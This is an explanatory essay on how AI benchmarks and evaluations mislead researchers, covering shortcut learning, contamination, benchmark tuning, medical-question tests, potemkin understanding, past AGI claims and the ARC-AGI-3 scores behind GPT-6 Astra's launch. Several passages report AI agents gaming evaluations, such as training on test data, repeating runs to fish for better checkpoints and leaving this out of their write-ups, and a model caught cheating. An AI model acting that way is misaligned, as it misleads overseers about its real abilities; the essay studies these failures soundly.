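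The same person can underestimate AI at first and overestimate it later. In a version of Dreyfuss and Raux's model in which the technology improves, people who project human difficulty onto AI adopt it later than they should. Once they adopt it, they use it even for tasks that people do better.

### Evidence against a strong effect on reliance

An experiment designed to confirm part of this account did not confirm it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

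More failures led to lower bids, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. But it hardly mattered whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams. People who saw failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and people who saw failures on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Under the theory of human projection, failures on easy diagrams should have lowered bids clearly more.

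The result limits the theory but doesn't refute it. Anthis and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and bids responded only weakly even to the tool's success rate. When failures fell from five in ten to one in ten, bids rose by 6 cents, although the tool should have been worth 20 cents more to someone who expected the observed rate to continue. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of difficulty smaller than 5 cents. Failures on easy tasks did lower participants' stated expectations of AI more than failures on hard tasks, so beliefs may have shifted without much effect on bids. That can't be the whole explanation, because people's choices also changed in the parenting experiment.

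Anthis and colleagues suggest that the important factor is whether users can see the pattern in a tool's failures. In their experiment, the diagrams appeared in order of complexity, so the failures were grouped together and users could easily spot the pattern. A pocket calculator is far less like a person than any chatbot, but nobody mistrusts it for being unable to hold a conversation, because everyone knows what it does. Users can't learn a similar pattern from a chatbot that misreads one question in a hundred for no visible reason.

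Familiarity with AI may also help. Among participants who had seen five failures, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less when the failures were on easy diagrams. Participants who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues found this only when they explored the data afterwards, so it needs a separate test. It would be consistent with people gradually learning that an AI's mistakes differ from a person's.

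## Why tests can mislead researchers

Unlike most users, researchers can choose the questions, control the conditions and count the results. They can still mistake one ability for another, because a test measures an ability only if systems that lack it usually fail. Some systems pass without the ability, and researchers can't tell which ones from the scores alone.

### Clever Hans

The classic case is Hans, a horse that seemed to add, handle fractions, read and tell the date, tapping out his answers with a hoof. His owner, a retired Berlin schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in the early 1900s. In 1904 a commission that included scientists and a circus manager looked for trickery and found none. Hans answered strangers even when von Osten was away.

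The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed one condition at a time. In some trials, the questioner didn't know the answer. For example, two people each whispered a number to Hans, so neither knew the sum. In other trials, blinkers kept Hans from seeing the questioner. Either change cut Hans's correct answers from about nine in ten to fewer than one in ten.

Pfungst watched the questioners to find out how the horse Hans answered correctly. A person who had just asked a question leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the person's head rose a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making these movements without asking anything. He also took the horse's place, tapping while people thought of a number and stopping when their heads moved. Nearly all of them revealed the number without realizing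 it.

The commission had checked for fraud and correctly found none. But in an ordinary demonstration, the horse would have tapped the same answers whether it was adding or reading cues from people, so more correct answers could not have shown which it was doing. Pfungst settled the question by removing the cue while leaving the arithmetic unchanged.

### Shortcut learning

The same problem occurs in machine learning, even without a questioner. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on a standard test but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a network that seems to recognize cows but relies on the grass around them.

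Even a careful developer can miss that a network has learned to recognize backgrounds instead of animals. Suppose a collection has 5,000 photographs of cows, 95 percent of them on grass, and 5,000 of camels, 95 percent of them on sand. The developer trains a network on 8,000 of the photographs and tests it on the other 2,000. A network that learned only that green ground means "cow" would label about 1,900 of those correctly without using any feature of the animals.

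Testing on held-back photographs would expose a network that had memorized the training ones, but not one that uses this rule, because the held-back photographs came from the same collection and have the same link between animal and ground. The rule would mislabel every photograph of a cow on a beach or a camel in a meadow.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network that recognizes cows by the grass around them does generalize. It works well on any cow on any grass, but it generalizes in a direction its developers did not intend. Training rewards correct labels however the network arrives at them, and the color of the ground is easier to learn than the shape of an animal.

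### What a pass is worth

The more often systems without an ability pass a test for it, the weaker the evidence a pass provides. Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems have some broad ability, and 95 percent of them, or 190, pass a test for it. If 5 percent of the other 800 also pass, that adds 40 passes. A system that passed then has a 190 in 230 chance of having the ability, or about 83 percent.

Now suppose that preparation lets 60 percent of the unable systems pass. They add 480 passes, so the chance that a passing system has the ability falls to 190 in 670, or 28 percent. The same score on the same test is now very weak evidence of ability.

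Failing the compromised test is still informative. Only 10 of the able systems fail, compared with 320 of the unable ones, so a system that fails has about a 3 percent chance of having the ability. Researchers can therefore use an old, heavily practiced benchmark to rule systems out long after they have stopped trusting a pass as evidence of the ability.

More tests of the same kind provide less evidence than they seem to. If a system passed three such tests and the results were independent, the probability that it is generally intelligent would rise to about 50 percent. But preparation that helps with one test often helps with the others, so the true figure would be lower, and many high scores may provide no more evidence than one.

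Contamination, tuning to a benchmark and reporting the best of many runs all push that 5 percent upward.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. It often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where many tests are available.

SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, consists of real bug reports from public software projects, and the fixes are also public. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the text of a bug report, without the code or even a list of files, and asked which file contained the bug. The highest accuracy was 76 percent on SWE-bench problems and 53 percent on problems from projects outside the benchmark.

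The 23-point gap suggests contamination, meaning that models had memorized some of the benchmark, but it doesn't show that they recalled three quarters of the answers. The 53 percent is harder to interpret, because a bug report often contains clues about which part of the program is involved, and a model may have learned a popular project's layout, as an experienced contributor would.

AI agents can also contaminate a test themselves. PostTrainBench asks an agent to improve an AI model that has had only its initial training. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 9.9 to 23.2 percent in about six months. But the highest-scoring agent, Claude Opus 4.6, drew 12 contamination flags in 84 runs, according to Stash's *Trend 6 — RSI for ML research itself*. An agent told to raise a score can do so by training the model on the test, and a check of the original training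 data would not catch this.

Models do more than copy their training data. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that models reproduce some training text word for word but lists "LLMs just memorize the training data" as a misconception. For Lin, the practical question is whether a particular output closely matches something in the training set. Researchers can sometimes check this, at least when the developer lets them search the data.

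### Tuning to a benchmark

A developer can prepare a system for a test without showing it the questions, by training it on whatever the test rewards. In April 2025 Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick with a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. The score came from an "experimental" version that Meta had optimized for conversation and that tended to give long, chatty answers. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

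The experimental version really was better at pleasing voters, just as Hans really was good at reading people, so the voters had not made an error. But it would have been a mistake to treat the score as a measure of the released model or of general ability.

Tuning a system for a test makes its score misleading when the test is supposed to measure something broader than its own tasks, as tests of general intelligence always are. But if a hospital wants a system to sort its mail and tests it on that task, training for the test is the same as training for the job, and the score is not misleading.

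### The best of many runs

Scores vary by chance, so a developer who runs a test repeatedly and reports the best result will overstate what the system can do. Suppose a system that lacks the tested ability has a 5 percent chance of passing on each attempt. Over 18 independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60 percent. Reporting the best of 18 attempts is therefore as misleading as the preparation in the earlier example, even if the system had no such preparation.

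Developers could test private variants of their models on LMArena and then publish the score of whichever did best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before the Llama 4 release.

The research group Epoch AI found AI models doing something similar in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on it. Each had 3,000 hours on an AI chip, no internet access, and instructions to beat a strong existing method.

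GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain when the methods were compared after similar amounts of time, and Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol reached 35 percent under a more generous assessment, but its method slowed training considerably. Even Sol's gain seems to have come from copying older techniques.

The models' own write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look useful. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the models' methods in detail as if they were new and effective. Owen and Bye found from the transcripts that both models recognized the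 repeats would inflate their scores, but they leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

Newer models did better, mainly because they remembered a published method rather than inventing one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which was probably in its training data. It never named the method in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO", and Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorization. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that Astra was far more inventive than Sol. Even the models that remembered the paper didn't match its original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text, so coming up with the idea was evidently not the only obstacle.

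The comparison is hard on the models in one respect, because Epoch chose SDPO knowing it had worked, and many methods people try don't. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might also have come up with nothing. The test therefore shows that the models fell short of a notable human success, but not whether they did worse than an average human attempt.

However, another experiment points to the same conclusion. The company Prime Intellect gave several models a research task without internet access, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results.

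### Medical questions without the picture

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested AI on medical benchmarks roughly as Pfungst tested Hans. They took questions that came with a medical image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash, and removed the image. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, but only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on questions from JAMA, another medical journal.

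That doesn't prove much by itself, because the text of a question may describe the patient well enough to answer it. So Gu and colleagues picked 175 of the New England Journal questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Some asked little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Each had five options, so guessing should give 20 percent. They then altered the options. GPT-5's scores were:

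| Options | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Same options in a new order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced with ones from other questions | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The text clearly helped GPT-5 answer. Some of the questions may have been in its training data, since many are online, or it may have picked the most common disease on the list. The options may also give a clue, because exam writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. Replacing the wrong options removed any such clue, and GPT-5's score without the image fell to chance.

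Gu and colleagues conclude that benchmarks reward test-taking tricks over medical understanding, but their results support a more moderate conclusion. In the bottom row of the table, where the options are the same in both columns, adding the image raised GPT-5's score from 20 percent to 91 percent, so the model must have relied heavily on the image. The shortcut inflated its score but did not replace the ability to interpret images.

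Scoring above 20 percent without the image is not strong evidence against a model either. A doctor who had to guess would also favor common diseases, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that such guesses are "not unreasonable". They instructed the models to reply only with an option. GPT-4o often refused anyway and scored 3.4 percent, so the most cautious model looks like the worst.

Some of the smaller effects may be noise. Without the image, GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right after the options were reordered, and Gu and colleagues treat this as a sign of shortcuts. With the image, it got eight more right after reordering, which they attribute mainly to random variation. They also report that replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" helped every model, but in their table the score of OpenAI's o3 without the image fell from 37.7 to 34.3 percent.

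In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3 percent to 51.7 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8 percent to 47.5 percent. They see this as evidence that the models had learned to pair particular questions and images with answers. But a model that only repeated memorized answers would have scored close to zero, because those answers were now wrong, and GPT-5 chose the new correct answer about half the time. Gu and colleagues concede that some of the new images may also have been harder to read. Without a doctor's score on both versions, we can't tell how much of the drop this explains.

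The most worrying finding is that some models chose the right answer without an image and then, in their explanations, described what the missing image showed. An examiner who suspected a lucky guess and asked for the reasoning would have been reassured.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Gu and colleagues found that the newer ones did better even under the stricter conditions, but the gains were smaller than in the ordinary scores.

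### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Many of the tests researchers give language models are exams written for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumption behind this practice. Two of the researchers had already measured the human generalization function, and this study applies a similar idea to exams.

Their argument starts from the fact that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can detect the misunderstanding with a question or two. In the formal version:

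1. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. The correct one is f*.
2. People's interpretations all belong to a set F_h, and those of language models to a set F_l.
3. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that, within F_h, only f* answers correctly. A person who gets them all right must have understood the concept.
4. If F_l contains interpretations that F_h does not, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. This is "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

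A model's score on a sample of exam questions would predict its score on more questions of the same kind, but not whether it can use the concepts elsewhere, which is what the exam is usually meant to measure.

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2 percent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had correctly defined. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme well but wrote lines that didn't fit it. When asked, it recognized that the lines didn't rhyme.

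The overall "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example of a concept, 0.40 for producing an example, and 0.40 for editing one. These figures are easy to misread. Random guessing would be right half the time on the first task, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 mean pure guessing. The models were wrong on about 28 percent of those questions. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger, and halves all three to undo it. But the paper's method doubles the error rate only for tasks where chance is one half, so the other two rates appear to be ordinary error rates of 40 percent.

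The post's other objections are better. Students often memorize definitions that they cannot apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues also did not test people on the same tasks. They argue, with examples, that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. Without human scores, nobody knows how much of the 40 percent is peculiar to machines. Everyone makes occasional mistakes, yet under the formal definition, a single mistake after someone defines a concept correctly makes their interpretation wrong.

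Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the complaint about definitions. In a simulation, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and found that this made only a modest difference to whether it could answer ten further questions all correctly. That standard is severe, because a model that was right 90 percent of the time would meet it only 35 percent of the time.

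They also tested whether models were consistent by asking each one to produce an example or non-example of a concept and later to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, did so less than 2 percent of the time. This test needs no comparison with humans, and it suggests that the incoherence was not a permanent feature of language models. Yet in another test, in which models graded their own answers to questions they had invented, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. All the models in the study are now old, and their error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

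### The first-step fallacy

Even a fair test of a narrow ability can mislead if researchers treat success as a step toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. He objected to the assumption that AI research had been moving along a continuum toward general intelligence, so that any improvement to any program counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

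Melanie Mitchell took up the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists systems that people had greeted as first steps, among them Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Her argument can be put like this:

1. A system succeeds at a narrow task that people find impressive.
2. Observers assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, and conclude that general intelligence is now closer.
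3. But the method that solved the task may not extend to the rest. In Mitchell's view the main obstacle along the supposed continuum has been common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.
4. So success at the task does not, by itself, show that general intelligence is any closer.

She adds that the names of tests encourage the mistake. If researchers call a set of questions a test of "reading comprehension", a program that scores higher than people on it seems to comprehend what it reads, even if it has only learned where in a passage the answers tend to be.

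The argument is sound within limits. It fits Deep Blue, whose chess methods contributed little to later chatbots, but GPT-3 has turned out differently. Its successors use the same basic approach, with more data, more computing power and further kinds of training, and they now write software, pass professional exams and prove famous conjectures. However adaptable these systems are, GPT-3 was a first step toward much greater breadth.

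Progress on specific tasks has also been very fast. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

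Mitchell's warning still applies to inferring general competence from high scores. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index of general capability. This shows that a top ranking on an index can't replace testing a model on the job itself. It doesn't show that the models are narrow, since many capable people would also fail to meet a particular employer's standard.

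The history suggests that researchers can tell a first step toward general intelligence from a dead end by asking whether the method that solved one task also solved others without a redesign, and whether each new skill took less preparation than the last. Deep Blue fails the first test. Language models pass it easily, but the evidence on the second is mixed, because developers have often used enormous amounts of practice to teach them new skills. In 2021 Mitchell could reasonably doubt that language models were a step toward general intelligence at all. The question now is how much closer the same methods can get to it.

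### What makes a test informative

Pfungst's method works for machines too. Researchers can change whatever a shortcut would depend on while keeping whatever the ability depends on. The system that passed the compromised test has a 28 percent chance of having the broad ability. It might then take a new version of the test that able systems pass 95 percent of the time and unable ones pass 5 percent of the time, even if they passed the first. The probability that it has the ability would rise to 88 percent if it passed and fall to 2 percent if it failed.

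The new version must not be harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. If only half of the systems with the ability could pass it, a failure would lower the probability that a system has the ability to 17 percent instead of 2. The swapped medical images have this weakness. Researchers can address it by giving both versions to people who have the ability and checking that they do equally well.

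Keeping the questions private is the most direct protection against contamination, but it is incomplete. A developer who knows the format can generate thousands of similar questions for practice, and a company that runs the test on its own computers has the questions from then on. Changing the wording, the order of the options or the names in a problem takes less work and lets researchers reuse an old test. These changes expose a system that has memorized particular sentences, but not one that has practiced the whole type of problem, because it will answer correctly however the question is worded.

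Only unfamiliar tasks test adaptability directly, and unpublished research questions are one source of them. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a Princeton project called CRUX, in which authors grade agents' attempts at research. The researchers also recorded their predictions before the runs, so they could not decide afterwards that they had expected the result. Such tests are expensive, and a task is no longer unfamiliar once it has been used.

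An average score can hide which tasks a system fails. Dhar and colleagues propose plotting a system's success against the difficulty of the tasks. Two systems might each solve 50 tasks out of 100, one solving the 50 easiest and the other a scattering from easy to hard. Their averages are identical, but only the first system's failures are predictable. Dhar and colleagues also define generality as 1 ÷ S, where S is the spread of a system's successes along the scale of difficulty. This definition is odd, because a system that could do only the easiest tasks would have a tiny spread and so count as extremely general. The plot is still useful, provided the scale reflects what is difficult for the machine and not only for people.

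Finally, readers need to know which version of the model took the test, what tools and surrounding software it used, how many attempts it had, and what counted as a pass. Lin recommends always stating the tools, software and settings when describing what a model can do. These conditions can matter more than the model. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, did not consider any of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because they depended heavily on how it counted attempts in which it caught the model cheating.

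Many benchmarks publish too little information for reviewers to judge them. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and could not reach a verdict on the other four because they had not published enough information.

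## Claims that general intelligence had arrived, from the 1950s to 2026

People have been announcing machines with general intelligence, or something close to it, since the 1950s. Most of these announcements followed a real success, such as one impressive performance or a long list of completed tasks, but in most cases the success was too limited to justify the claim.

### The General Problem Solver

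In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program that they called the General Problem Solver (GPS). Most programs of the time contained a method for one type of problem. GPS kept its method separate from any subject, so in principle it could work on problems about anything. The method, means-ends analysis, went like this:

1. Compare the current situation with the goal and find a difference.
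2. Look in a table for an action that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the action is possible, take it and compare again.
4. If something prevents it, make removing the obstacle a new goal and start again from step 1.

Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the example of a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery, so getting one becomes the next goal, and the parent calls a repair shop.

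Simon and Newell were already making large claims for such programs. An earlier one, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 theorems from a famous logic textbook. In a 1958 article they wrote that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create", and that the range of problems these machines could handle would match the human mind's "in a visible future". They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs.

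Simon and Newell were right that computers would beat the world chess champion and prove an important new theorem, but wrong by decades about when. In 1968 the best chess programs still played like ordinary amateurs, and Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. The first important theorem came in 1996, if the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s, counts as important. Simon had made a broader prediction in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

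GPS had some breadth. A 1969 book by George Ernst and Newell described it solving eleven kinds of problem, including simple calculus and the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. But for each kind, a person first had to list the objects, the possible actions and the differences that mattered, in a form the program could use. Someone who hears the river puzzle in plain words has to work all this out alone, and it is often the hard part. GPS was therefore not adaptable, because it could not take on a new kind of problem without this preparation. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that the name had caused needless excitement and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

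### Watson on Jeopardy!

In February 2011 IBM's Watson played the American quiz show Jeopardy! against two former champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, and won. Clues on the show can cover any subject and often contain puns, so the win looked like evidence of wide knowledge and a good command of English.

Watson searched about 200 million stored pages for possible answers to each clue. It then used more than a hundred techniques to score the evidence for each answer and pressed the buzzer only if the best score was high enough. IBM had tuned the scoring on thousands of old clues.

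IBM did not say that Watson had general intelligence. In *AGI Progress Report*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng quotes a promotional video from that year. It describes the challenge of making computers "operate at anything like the level of a human mind", then promises a system that could be "applied to all sorts of applications in the world". A viewer could easily conclude that IBM had met the challenge. Ng writes that some people did overestimate Watson's technology.

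One of Watson's mistakes should have made people cautious about calling it generally intelligent. In the category "U.S. Cities", Watson had to identify the city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The answer was Chicago. Watson said Toronto, though even a person who didn't know the answer would have named an American city. Watson's confidence was low, but the rules of the final round required an answer.

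IBM later sold Watson for other work, including medicine. Each new field needed its own documents and practice questions with known answers. For Jeopardy!, decades of broadcasts had supplied the questions.

### Gato

DeepMind's Gato, announced in May 2022, had a better claim to breadth than Watson because one network performed very different kinds of task. *A Generalist Agent*, DeepMind's paper on Gato, describes how the company converted text, images, button presses and robot movements into a single kind of sequence and trained the network to predict what came next. Gato could then caption a photograph, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It trained on 604 tasks and reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. Most of the experts were programs already trained on a single task, and Gato learned by imitating them.

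Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, declared that "the game is over", meaning that the main task left was to make models like Gato bigger and better. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in the Scientific American article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, pointing out that Gato rarely did as well as other systems of the time. Two of Gato's three best captions for a photograph of a baseball pitcher mentioned players who weren't in the picture.

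Doing worse than specialists is weak evidence against general intelligence, since people also do worse than specialists at most things. DeepMind's results on unfamiliar tasks are more useful. The company gave Gato further training on four tasks it had held back from the original training. Gato's earlier training helped with three of them, but not with the Atari game Boxing, whose images looked unlike the earlier training data. So Gato could build on its training to some extent, but it needed new demonstrations for each task, and the benefit depended on how familiar the task looked.

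Marcus thought human-level AI was probably decades away. Several of his examples of what AI could not do are now out of date. Later models can do the basic arithmetic that GPT-3 struggled with, and they can draw a horse riding an astronaut, which image generators then could not. De Freitas was partly right about the direction of research, because today's leading models are also single networks that handle text and images and operate computers. But nobody in 2022 had evidence that only scale was missing, and developers have since added much besides scale, including extensive training in step-by-step reasoning.

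### Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence

In March 2023 a team at Microsoft Research led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of GPT-4. They concluded that the model "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI.

The team did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they relied less on standard benchmarks and made up strange tasks. They asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in a programming language for technical diagrams, to prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It did all three fairly well. This was better evidence than Gato's list of tasks, because probably no one at OpenAI had prepared the model to draw unicorns this way. But the team chose which examples to show, and mostly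 had no human scores for comparison. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments on the same version of the model, and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI.

Bubeck's team acknowledged much of this. They called their approach subjective and informal, and said it might not meet rigorous scientific standards. They also wrote that GPT-4 was far from able to do everything a human can do, which is one common definition of AGI. It could not learn from experience, had no long-term memory, and was poor at planning ahead. It got sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right only 58 percent of the time when asked for the answer alone, but did far better when it wrote out the steps.

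The paper's title became much better known than these caveats, which have held up well. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of zero for both memory storage and on-the-spot reasoning. Developers then made rapid progress on reasoning by training models to write out their steps. Some skeptics' estimates look less reliable. After the first wave of chatbots, Ng wrote that the field might be one year into a "50- or 100-year journey". That is harder to believe now that AI systems prove famous conjectures.

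### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might look back on this as the time someone created AGI, perhaps with this model. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

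Huang gave no definition. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". That description sets no threshold. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the systems had to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and the company's launch post did not use the term AGI.

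Huang had also made the claim before. In March 2026 he said that AGI had "already been achieved", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* If that was true, AGI can't have arrived with Astra in September. Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra and owned a stake in OpenAI, which is a reason to ask Huang for evidence but doesn't make him wrong. Marcus complained that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

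### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

Brockman's main evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to discover for themselves. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

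ARC Prize also tried to make the games differ from one another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which the designers looked for a single program that could solve two games. They considered the games too similar if that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The score for each level compares the player's actions with a person's:

Level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

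The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level. The ratio in brackets can't go above 1.15, so one lucky shortcut does not distort the result. In a five-level game, the levels count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human figure on every level scores 25 percent. A model that matches the human figure on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40 percent.

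A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a model solved almost nothing, though in March 2026 it nearly meant that. The highest-scoring of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.5 percent on the 55 non-public games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. A model could get that score by completing only the introductory level of four games at human speed.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. It tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Every game is therefore possible for some people, but a typical person would fail many of them.

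### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long histories, using the two settings that OpenAI had tried on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

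| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter also saved money. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, while the one that scored 62.7 percent cost $26,098. With the adapter, Astra did nearly as well at the lowest reasoning setting, "none", as at the highest. There should be little hidden reasoning to keep at "none", so summarizing the history may account for much of the gain, but ARC Prize's results don't separate the effect of summarizing from that of keeping the reasoning.

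The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them alike. The adapter shows more about what a customer can get from Astra, because any developer can use the same settings. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage with the standard harness, which Astra did not do.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's score of 99.9 percent beside Sol's 7.8 percent, and that comparison spread. However, Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. A footnote says that Astra ran with two changed settings, but not that Sol ran without them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had repeated the comparison without mentioning the difference.

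With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. The closest figures for Sol with the adapter are OpenAI's from July, when the two settings nearly tripled its score on the easier public games. If its score on the non-public games rose in the same proportion, Sol would get about 22 percent. Astra is far ahead either way, but by less than in the published comparison. The same launch post lists a stronger rival than Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 30.2 percent. If that score came from the standard harness, Astra roughly doubled the previous best.

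### Launch figures that changed

OpenAI changed several other numbers during the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the launch post. The table shows the main changes, and its last column comes from a later copy of the post. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and in the exploit test, a model tries to attack software through recently discovered flaws.

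| Figure | First version | Changed to | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, recent exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

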